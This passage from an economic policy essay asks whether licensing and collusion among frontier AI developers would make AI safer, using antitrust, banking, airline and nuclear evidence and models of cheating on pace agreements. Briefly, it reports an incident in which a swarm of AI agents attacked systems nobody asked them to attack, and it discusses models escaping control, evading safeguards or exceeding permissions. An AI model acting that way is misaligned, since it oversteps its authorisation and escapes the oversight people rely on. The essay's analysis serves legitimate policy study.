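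The case centred on a 1955 agreement in which the carmakers gave one another access to their pollution-control patents. The agreement also features in the later private lawsuits known as *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. Sharing patents could have spread good ideas faster, but it also meant that a company had little to gain by being first with a better device, because it could not keep the device from its rivals. The government alleged that the companies also agreed on when to install devices and limited what they would pay for outsiders' patents. They allegedly declared that it was technologically impossible to install exhaust controls as early as regulators wanted, then changed their position when outside firms produced devices that the regulators could require instead.

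The Justice Department had already decided against criminal charges, and the civil case never reached trial. On 29 October 1969 a court approved a consent decree, a settlement that binds the parties like a judgment. The companies admitted no guilt and paid no fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting joint positions to regulators on safety and emission standards. New York City appealed, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) upheld the settlement.

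The restrictions remained in dispute for more than a decade. In 1981 a judge reversed an order that would have let them lapse, because the Justice Department had not published the required explanation of how ending them would affect competition. The parties then agreed to new terms without a trial or any finding of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). So no court established that the carmakers had conspired, or how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived if they had competed.

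### The European case on diesel exhaust

The European Commission went further in 2021, when it fined German carmakers over an agreement they acknowledged. The case concerned a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into a diesel car's exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the carmaker must then install a bigger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often.

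Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, agreed on the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also shared their estimates of average AdBlue use. This let each work out roughly how thoroughly the others planned to clean their exhaust. For example, a car that must travel 16,000 kilometres between refills of a 16-litre tank can use only a litre per 1,000 kilometres. According to Sharing4Good's *Antitrust*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so. The conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

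The fines came to €875 million. Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021) reports that Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it received immunity under the Commission's programme for cartel members that come forward. Volkswagen received a 45% reduction for helping with the investigation. The Commission also reduced the fines by 10% because the companies had settled, and by 20% because it had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

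The settlement leaves it uncertain what effect the agreement had in practice. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission did not have to prove that the companies carried it out. The Commission also did not determine whether their cars cleaned exhaust better than the law required. It dropped a related charge about particle filters for petrol cars because it lacked evidence. Rebstock's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* defends BMW, stating that the talks did not influence its products, that it made its tanks much larger than the agreed size, and that the Commission acknowledged this. BMW says the talks were meant to help fuel companies build a convenient refilling network.

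Both car cases involved agreements about spending that mostly benefits other people, rather than about car prices. Frontier AI companies would be similarly tempted to agree to limit precautions against catastrophe. But competition authorities have little reason to sue companies whose agreement makes products safer, so these cases cannot show how often collusion over safety does harm.

### What follows for AI licensees

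**A price agreement** could speed up the race unless it also gave each licensee a fixed share of customers. A company that had filled its share would then have to turn away customers who preferred its model, and it would be tempted to cheat by accepting them.

**A pace agreement** has a better chance of slowing development, but its members would still look for ways to compete that it did not cover. If they limited only the size of training runs, for example, they might spend more on methods that get better results from the same computing power. If each licensee expected its future allowance to depend on how many chips it owned, the agreement would also encourage companies to build up chips, much as the German coal quotas encouraged a build-up, and they could then race much faster if the agreement collapsed.

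**An agreement on safety practice** could set either a minimum or a maximum standard. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter about the diesel investigation, the European Commission raised no objection to the carmakers' joint minimum quality requirements for parts of the exhaust system, partly because each company remained free to set stricter ones. Licensees could likewise agree to test every model for at least four weeks, with each free to test for longer.

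A minimum can still become a maximum if the companies also share their plans. A licensee that knows its rivals will stop after four weeks has less commercial reason to continue into a fifth.

Licensees could also weaken safety rules by agreeing on what to tell the authority. The smog decree restricted joint positions on standards, but the Commission accepted talks about a common position on future laws, as long as the carmakers did not use them to coordinate their market conduct. A joint position is riskier when the regulator depends on the companies to know what is technically possible. In the smog case, outside firms could disprove the carmakers' alleged claim by building a working device. Under licensing, independent researchers might be unable to disprove AI developers' claims unless the authority gave them access to frontier models.

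## Whether protected profits turn into safety

The extra profits from collusion could improve safety by relieving a company's shortage of cash or by giving it a stronger incentive to keep its licence. The second effect better supports the case for collusion because it applies even to a company that already has plenty of money and cares only about profit.

### How a valuable licence encourages care

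Licence value is the expected future profit that a company loses if the authority withdraws its licence. If a licence brings in $4 billion in profit a year indefinitely, and the company discounts future profit at 10% a year, the licence is worth $40 billion. If collusion raises the yearly profit to $16 billion, the licence is worth $160 billion.

A small illustration, with invented numbers in billions of dollars, shows what this does to safety. A company that spends e on safety has an accident with probability

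0.1/(1 + e),

which is 10% if it spends nothing. An accident costs it a licence worth V and nothing else. The company wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, e + 0.1V/(1 + e). It keeps spending until another dollar of safety work saves exactly a dollar of expected loss, which happens at

e = √(0.1V) − 1.

The last row of the table shows what the company would spend if it had to bear an accident's full cost to society, which the example sets at 4,000.

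| What the company loses in an accident | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Society's expected loss plus the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (competitive licence) | 1 | 5% | 201 |
| 160 (cartel licence) | 3 | 2.5% | 103 |
| 4,000 (full cost to society) | 19 | 0.5% | 39 |

The cartel licence halves the risk, a large benefit for an extra 2 of spending. But the company still spends less than a sixth of what it should, because it treats a loss of 4,000 as a loss of 160. Each further increase in rents also reduces the risk by less. Halving the risk again would take a licence worth 640, and the company would spend the right amount only if its licence were worth as much as the damage the company could do.

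The result also depends on how likely the company thinks the authority is to withdraw its licence after an accident. If it puts the chance at one in four, a licence worth 160 motivates it no more than one worth 40 that it would be sure to lose, and it goes back to spending 1. If it puts the chance at one in sixteen or lower, it spends nothing. A government could therefore get the same improvement by making withdrawal certain as by letting the licensees quadruple their profits.

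Collusion may even make an authority less likely to withdraw a license. It can close one of ten competing licensees and let customers move to the others, but it may not dare to close one of three that each hold a third of the market. There is a precedent in accounting, where a criminal indictment destroyed Arthur Andersen in 2002 and reduced the big international firms from five to four. The collapse of KPMG would have left three. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, American prosecutors settled for $456 million and did not put the firm on trial.

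Future profits also have to look secure to motivate spending on safety. Suppose each year brings a 15% chance that the licence becomes worthless for some other reason, such as a new government or a rival's decisive breakthrough. The $16 billion a year is then worth only $64 billion, and the company spends $1.5 billion on safety and runs a 4% risk. Executives who believe that one company will soon win the race have few later profits to protect, however high their prices are now.

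One version of the argument strongly favours collusion. Suppose five licensees hold licences worth 160 each, and an accident at any of them would lead the authority to close the whole industry. Each company deciding alone still spends 3 on safety, because it ignores the other four licences it puts at risk, and the chance of at least one accident is about 12%. A group maximising joint profit would count the combined licence value of 800 and have each member spend 7.9, which lowers the chance to about 5%. That benefit comes from deciding on safety together, so an agreement limited to a minimum safety standard could deliver it without high prices.

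The illustration leaves out the gains from skipping precautions. A developer that skips them saves their cost and may also reach the market first. In the race models, the extra money made companies hurry more when there were many of them. Most economic research on the choice between protecting a licence and risking it is about banks.

### Bank charters and the temptation to gamble

A bank charter is permission to take deposits. It is worth more when the bank has few competitors, and its owners lose it if the bank fails, as in the earlier models that Suarez (1994) describes in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking*. Much of the damage from a failure falls on others, especially the public insurer that repays depositors. Insured depositors have no reason to avoid a reckless bank. Similarly, an AI company's customers have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would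 hit everyone.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, compare what a bank gains by gambling now with what it would lose later. If the gamble succeeds with probability θ, next year's money is worth δ times this year's, and the charter would be worth V next year, the bank stays prudent as long as the immediate gain is no more than

(1 − θ)δV.

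For example, a bank with deposits of 100 might choose between prudent loans, which earn 8 a year, and reckless loans, which earn 12 with a probability of 80% and otherwise lose everything and close the bank. If the bank pays its depositors 4 a year, prudence earns it 4 a year, which makes its charter worth 40 when δ is 0.9. Gambling has an expected profit of 0.8 × (12 − 4), or 6.4, which is 2.4 more than prudence earns this year. But it also brings a 20% chance of losing future profits worth 36 today, an expected loss of 7.2, so the bank stays prudent.

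If competition for deposits pushes the interest up to 7, prudence earns 1 a year and the charter is worth 10. Gambling gains the bank 3, which exceeds the expected loss of 1.8 on the 9 it puts at risk, so the bank gambles. The reckless loans are no better than before, but the bank has less to lose by making them. With these numbers, it needs a yearly margin of at least 1.6 to stay prudent.

Regulators usually respond by making owners put in more of their own money. Suppose the bank must add 10 of this money to its loans, at a cost of 12% a year. The requirement cuts the gain from gambling from 3 to 1.16, since the owners would now lose their 10 as well if the gamble failed. But it also cuts the prudent profit from 1 to 0.6 and the value of the charter from 10 to 6, so the expected loss of future profits falls to 1.08. That is less than the gain of 1.16, so the bank is still slightly better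 off gambling. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that such requirements also encourage gambling by lowering the value of the charter, and that a limit on deposit rates is a useful addition because it raises that value.

A legal cap on deposit rates limits price competition between banks, much as a price agreement would. The United States had such a cap from the 1930s to the 1980s, and its experience gives reasonable support to the idea that suppressing price competition can make companies safer. But the government, not the banks, set the cap, and it also employed bank examiners.

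Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the theory on large American banking companies after the rules that had sheltered them began to loosen. States let more banks open branches, and other financial companies began to compete for the same savings. Keeley measured the value of each company's charter by comparing the company's stock market valuation with the value of the assets in its accounts. Companies with more valuable charters held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk considered them safer. The measure is imperfect because investors also pay more for a well-run bank, which may be safer whether or not it has market power.

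### The argument that protected banks are riskier

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) pointed out that earlier models assumed that banks choose their risk directly. In practice, much of the risk depends on what borrowers do with the money, and a bank with market power charges them more.

Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. One succeeds 98% of the time and pays 112. The other succeeds 85% of the time and pays 113. If the project fails, the business repays nothing. When the business owes 104, its owner can expect to make 7.84 from the safer project (98% of 8) and 7.65 from the riskier one (85% of 9). When it owes 108, the figures are 3.92 and 4.25, so the owner switches to the riskier project. The higher interest rate leaves the owner so little profit from the safer project that a small extra payoff outweighs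 a much greater chance of failure.

*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) added that high loan rates give the bank more income from the loans that are repaid, which helps it absorb losses. In a model with both effects, the risk of failure can fall at first as banks are added, then rise. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2020) calls the theory ambiguous.

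AI developers also have customers whose behaviour affects safety. A company that builds a medical assistant on a licensee's model has to decide how thoroughly to check the assistant's answers. If a cartel raised the fee for using the model, the company would have a thinner margin and so less to lose by skimping on checks. This is a reason to expect price-fixing to make AI products less safe, even if licensees became more careful. The effect matters much less for dangers that arise inside a licensee, such as a model escaping control during training.

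### A natural experiment with small-town banks

Comparing towns where banks compete with towns where banks are sheltered from competition could not settle the dispute. As Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains, a thriving town attracts both more banks and more borrowing, so the effects of prosperity would look like effects of competition.

Carlson and his co-authors found a way round this using nineteenth-century American banking law. The founders of a national bank had to put up $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a town in the next size band, with population determined by the census. When a town grew from 5,900 to 6,100 people, little else about it changed, but a new bank now needed twice as much capital, while existing banks carried on under the old requirement. The researchers could therefore isolate the effect of protection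 from newcomers by comparing banks in towns just above and just below the threshold.

In the version of their paper published in 2022, Carlson and colleagues found that where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. Protection from new entrants therefore made banks more careful even though there was no federal deposit insurance to exploit at the time.

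This is the best evidence that protection from competition makes firms both slower and safer, but it may not carry over completely to AI. A bank that lends less both grows more slowly and takes less risk. An AI developer can slow down without doing any more safety work, or do more development and safety work at the same time. The law also protected those banks only from new competitors and didn't let them fix prices. Licensing would give AI developers the same kind of protection even without collusion.

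### Airlines, reactors and emissions tests

Other industries show when money or competition affects safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profit margins went on to have more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was clearest for smaller carriers, which suggests that cash was part of the explanation, since a small airline in a bad year is most likely to put off maintenance.

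Airline passengers care about safety, and an airline cannot hide a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's shares fell after crashes for which it was to blame, but not after other crashes. The owners therefore bear a good part of the loss, and safety work that costs less than a crash is worth paying for if the company has the money.

High air fares did not guarantee that airlines would spend the extra income on safety. Until 1978 a federal board set American air fares and kept new airlines out, but the airlines spent much of the resulting income competing through more frequent flights and better service. Accident rates continued to fall after Congress ended the controls. Similarly, if a licensed AI developer spent its extra income from collusion on training runs to compete with other licensees, high prices would bring little gain in profit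 or safety.

Nuclear power gives a different result. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the rest, before and after the sales, using the nuclear regulator's data on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse, and some measures suggest it improved.

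Here the end of protection did no visible harm, probably in part because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the concentration of reactors under fewer owners raised operating performance by about 10%. Deregulation shifted much of the cost of poor performance from customers to the reactor's owner, and equipment that keeps a reactor running often also keeps it safe. Government inspectors worked at every plant both before and after the sale.

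Competition clearly did harm in emissions testing in New York State, where car owners had to have their exhaust tested at private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 sites. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Owners of dirty cars want a lenient test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does it.

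Bennett and colleagues argue that this problem is worse where garages cannot compete on price, because leniency is then one of the few things they can offer. Fixed prices would therefore not necessarily push AI licensees to compete on safety. They would compete on whatever their customers value, and some customers value a model that refuses fewer requests.

| Industry | Effect on safety | Who can judge safety | Who bears the loss | What customers want |
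|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Shelter from rivals reduced risk | Supervisors and uninsured lenders, in part | The owners, up to the value of the bank, then depositors or their insurer | Insured depositors are indifferent |
| Airlines | Higher profits went with fewer accidents | Inspectors beforehand, everyone after a crash | Passengers and the airline | Safety |
| Nuclear reactors | Exposure to competition did no measurable harm | Inspectors at the plant | The owner for a shutdown, mostly the public for a large release of radiation | Cheap electricity |
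| Emissions tests | More rivals brought more leniency | Almost nobody | The public | A pass |

Reducing everyday AI errors is like improving airline safety. Users notice and dislike errors, so a developer has a commercial reason to reduce them and may do so faster with more money. Safeguards against misuse are more like emissions tests, because strictness can drive customers away. A researcher whose harmless question about a virus is refused may switch to another model, and so may someone with a harmful question. This puts pressure on developers to loosen their safeguards. An agreement among licensees on minimum safeguards would reduce that pressure, but an agreement on price alone would probably increase it.

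The danger that a powerful model escapes human control resembles the danger from a nuclear reactor or a bank, in that customers neither see it nor pay to avoid it, and most of the loss falls on other people. In both industries, inspectors watched the companies and could shut them down. Protected profits helped in banking, but no study cited here shows that they can replace inspectors.

### What AI developers earn and what they spend

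Outsiders knew little about the finances of companies whose main business is frontier AI before Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion, nearly all of it from a change in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that change and some other items, such as pay in shares, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or about 10% of revenue. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

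Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted margin at 11%, without any cartel. The argument that developers need protected profits to fund safety therefore does not fit Anthropic, which can pay for any safety test its managers think worthwhile. The figures also weaken Doctorow's claim that the companies lose money on every customer, at least for Anthropic in that quarter.

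Spending on safety is much harder to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July.

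That percentage gives a rough ceiling, in dollars, on computing for safety research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If all of it had gone to research, and the week in July was typical, safety would have used about $600 million, or less than 4% of revenue. If half went to serving customers, the figure would be about $300 million. Neither figure includes safety researchers' salaries, security staff or the filters that detect misuse during ordinary use, so total spending on safety could be considerably higher.

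One week of data cannot show whether the share rises as a company gets richer. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023, so its safety research could have grown a lot since then even if the share fell. The argument for cartel rent depends on how much of each additional dollar goes to safety, which nobody has published. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no figure comparable even to Anthropic's.

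Safety ratings allow a cruder comparison, in which the most profitable developers did not receive the highest grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade the developers for its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. In 2024, Google's parent company had made a profit of about $100 billion and Meta about $62 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI had lost billions.

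This counts against the idea that money alone makes companies safer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of licence value, because Google and Meta earn most of their profit from advertising and would have kept it if they had lost the right to train frontier models. A company whose whole value depends on its licence has more reason to protect that licence, and the ranking is at least consistent with this. But with only four companies, differences in founders and staff could explain the grades just as well.

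### Where extra resources go

OpenAI's experience shows how a commitment can fail even when resources are growing. In July 2023 it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team assigned to this work never received close to that amount, according to people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI was raising money easily at the time, but computing power was scarce because other teams wanted it for products and new models.

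Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a developer should take computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from its work on capabilities. A cartel would face the same choice. In Gan's baseline, taking the computing power from customers and doing the research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is instead 25%, it falls to 14%. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing more about safety.

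A price cartel would free computing power, because higher prices would reduce sales and fewer chips would be needed to serve customers. A company could use the spare chips for safety research or for its next training run. If it cared only about profit, it would choose whichever was more profitable.

Long-term contracts may push companies towards growth. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $630 billion for computing capacity, according to Tully, and cannot cancel about 70% of that. A company with bills this large needs its revenue to keep rising, so pausing new models becomes riskier. It could still fill the capacity by serving more people with its existing models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a developer that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. That works only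 if customers want that much more of the existing models, and cartel prices would reduce demand.

A company's legal form could also affect how it spends the extra profit from collusion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust with no financial stake generally chooses most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to make the company pay the extra profit to them.

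Managers with that much freedom can spend the money on safety, but also on winning the race. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. In his account, the core of the company's plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Even so, Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had, on its own, put off training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A financially comfortable developer is evidently willing to wait a little, but this one delay doesn't show whether more profit would lead to a longer one. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders doubt whether safety and the race can be reconciled at all.

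Better figures are possible. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes computing power as one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer log every use of its chips, publish the totals as often as every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, so that a company could not relabel a training run as safety work.

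They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, it is more than the 4% that goes to research without capability benefits in their example. Auditors could then detect a large training run more reliably than a broken promise to double safety research. A government that tolerated a cartel in exchange for safety spending would have trouble checking that the companies had spent what they promised.

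### From accidents that recur to a catastrophe that may not

A frontier AI licence could be very valuable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. That figure is only a rough guide to the licence's value, since it includes the company's cash and whatever it could earn without a licence. In the earlier formula, a company with a licence worth 1,000 spends 9 on safety and has an accident risk of 1%. If collusion doubled the licence's value, the company would spend 13 and the risk would fall to 0.7%. The companies may already have so much to lose that a cartel would add little to safety.

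The formula assumes that the company knows how much safety its money buys. Airlines have a fair idea, because decades of accidents and near misses have shown which precautions work. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. Suppose five licensees each release two models a year, and each model carries a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 37%. If each model carried half that risk, it would be 61%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the companies had halved the danger, and managers could take it as proof that they were spending too much.

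A large enough AI disaster may also leave no authority to withdraw the developer's licence and no market in which the licence has value. After a plane crash, by contrast, the airline still has to answer to its passengers, and its rivals can learn from the accident. The developer's owners would lose everything, so a rational owner would still take care to prevent such a disaster, but only as much as the value of what they own would justify. An executive who thought it impossible would take no extra care, and would have no series of smaller losses to learn from.

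Regulators of rare disasters try to solve this problem by counting smaller failures that could lead to a large one. Hausman's study relies on such records, since none of the reactors it covers melted down. AI developers could report each time a model evades a safeguard or acts outside its permissions, and the authority could make the licence depend on those reports. The risk of losing a valuable licence would then give developers a reason to prevent failures that happen often enough to count, but a company with $160 billion at stake would also have a strong reason not to report them.

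Small failures are a good guide to large ones only if both have the same causes. On 20 April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. The rig exploded that evening, killing eleven people. Its safety record covered injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, but the explosion came from losing control of the well. A developer could similarly build an excellent record of preventing wrong answers and data leaks while learning little about whether its strongest model would obey it.

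The banking studies come closest to the AI case because they involve rare failures that largely harm others, but researchers could observe many banks and count the ones that failed. The studies make it reasonable to expect that a valuable, revocable licence would discourage recklessness that managers can recognise. They give much less reason to expect that it would lead its holder to fund research into dangers that no company has yet experienced.

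## Whether an agreement to slow down would hold

Joint planning slows research only while every licensee keeps to the plan. Each licensee would gain most by secretly carrying on while the others slowed down, so the agreement has to make cheating unattractive. Price cartels have the same problem, and some have coped with it for decades. They usually punish cheats afterwards, which may be too late in a race.

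### What a cheat stands to gain

Suppose that keeping to an agreement on pace is worth 10 a year to a licensee. It could instead start a secret training run that wins a one-off prize of 200 and ends the contest. If δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year, keeping to the agreement is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

Compliance is worth at least 200 to a company only when δ, the value it places on next year relative to this year, is at least 0.95. A company with a δ of 0.9 values compliance at 100, so it cheats.

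The temptation to cheat is much smaller in a price cartel. If two companies earn 10 each, one can earn 20 once by undercutting the other, and the threshold under the earlier formula for price cartels is only 0.50. The rival can punish the price-cutter afterwards because the two still compete, whereas nobody can punish a company that has already won the race.

| Agreement and reward for cheating | Lowest δ at which a member complies |
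|---|---|
| Price, two members, 20 once | 0.50 |
| Price, five members, 50 once | 0.80 |
| Pace, prize of 200 | 0.95 |
| Pace, prize of 200, with a 30% chance that a disaster leaves the cheat with nothing | 0.93 |
| Pace, prize of 1,000 | 0.99 |

In this example, fear of a disaster deters cheating only slightly. A developer that thinks its secret run has a 30% chance of ending in disaster still expects to win 140.

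The extra profit from a cartel could help more. If a price agreement raised the value of compliance from 10 to 20 a year, members would keep to the agreed pace as long as δ was at least 0.90. But if high prices also doubled the value of leading, the prize would rise to 400 and the threshold would return to 0.95.

Suspicion makes cheating more likely. A company with a δ of 0.96 values compliance at 250 and is content to wait. If it believes there is a 5% chance each year that another member will secretly win and leave it with nothing, compliance is worth only 114, and it has reason to cheat first. In this example, a chance of just over 1% a year is enough to give it that reason. An agreement could therefore collapse among companies that would all have kept to it if they had trusted one another.

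Most cheating would be minor. A licensee might move a few thousand extra chips to research and gain a month's lead, and the others could respond by speeding up too. As long as nobody can win outright, a pace agreement works much like a price cartel, and the threat of retaliation may be enough to deter cheating. The agreement is weakest when members think a decisive capability is within reach, which is also when its supporters most want it to hold.

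### What rivals can see

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's main difficulty is policing its members. They can agree on a price easily enough, but each can then offer secret discounts. The others rarely see these discounts, so when they lose customers they have to judge whether a rival is cheating or they have just had a bad month. Stigler concluded that collusion works best where buyers reveal the prices they pay, as governments do when they publish the bids for a contract.

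The same kind of inference would be very slow for AI. Suppose the improvement from one model to the next varies by half its average size even when nobody cheats, and a developer that cheats improves its models 30% faster than the agreement allows. Its rivals would need to watch about twelve releases, or six years at two releases a year, before the excess was twice as large as chance would normally produce. Members of a price cartel with equally erratic weekly sales figures could reach the same confidence in twelve weeks.

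Rivals have other clues, such as chip orders, new data centres and hiring. A frontier training run needs so much hardware and electricity that a company could hardly hide the equipment. But the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. A company can also keep a finished model for internal use and improve its methods without releasing anything. Real companies therefore monitor each other less well than the two firms in *Racing to Ruin*, which do so perfectly.

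Detection matters more in an agreement on pace than in one on prices, because the other members have to catch a company that cheats before it wins the race. With a δ of 0.90 and a prize of 200, a company that would lose everything if discovered complies when the chance of discovery is at least 50%. If discovery only restarts the race, and the company expects to earn 40 from the restarted race, the chance has to be at least about 63%.

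A long secret project is more likely to be discovered than a short one. If the other developers have a 20% chance of noticing it in any year, a project that takes three years has a 49% chance of being discovered, while one that takes six months has an 11% chance. As AI automates more of AI research, the time needed to gain a decisive lead may shrink, and the agreement would then need faster detection to stay as stable as before.

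### How long cartels last

Price cartels have lasted longer than the theory might suggest. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed studies of cartels across many industries and periods. The average cartel lasted around five years, but many fell apart within a year or so and others survived for decades.

Cheating ended some cartels, but more often they ended because new competitors entered the market or the members could not agree on how to adjust when conditions changed. The cartels that lasted tended to have an organisation that collected figures, settled disputes and revised the terms.

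An agreement to slow AI development might only need to last five years, since Amodei thinks even an extra year or two would do a great deal of good. But changing conditions would be an especially severe problem for AI licensees. Better methods could make a limit on the size of training runs pointless within months, and the members would have to negotiate again, each with a different interest in the outcome.

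The companies also start from different positions. Suppose the leader earns 25 a year under the agreement and the third-place company earns 5. A secret run would give the leader a 90% chance of winning the prize of 200 and the third-place company a 30% chance, and either would be left with nothing if it failed. The leader complies only if δ is at least about 0.86, and the third-place company only if it is at least 0.92. The third-place company is therefore more likely to cheat, despite its much lower chance of winning, because it has so little to lose.

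If the leader paid the laggard 3 a year, both would comply at a δ of roughly 0.88. Cartels have often used such payments, but an agreement limited to safety would probably not include them. An agreement to slow down might therefore hold better if the licensees also shared profits, which is the part of collusion that costs customers most.

### The call for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They feared this automation could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing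 AI development across the whole frontier.

The statement's signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A company that knows its rivals also worry about the race has less reason to assume they will cheat on an agreement.

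Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

Amodei made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, persuaded by two developments. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

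Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

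Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Only the limits on progress would amount to a pace agreement. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

The heads of three rival companies replied to Amodei's essay the day it appeared (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The essay came out at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through.

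A cartel would have had to settle on a rate of progress, a starting date and a penalty for going faster. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes contains any of these. The most specific promise came from Altman, who said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, responded late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

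Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. On 15 September its head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the talks had probably begun before Amodei's essay. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Lehane as saying that the companies were cooperating to "prioritize safety". That could mean anything from comparing test results, which antitrust law mostly tolerates, to discussing when each would train its next model.

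### The lawsuit and the government's response

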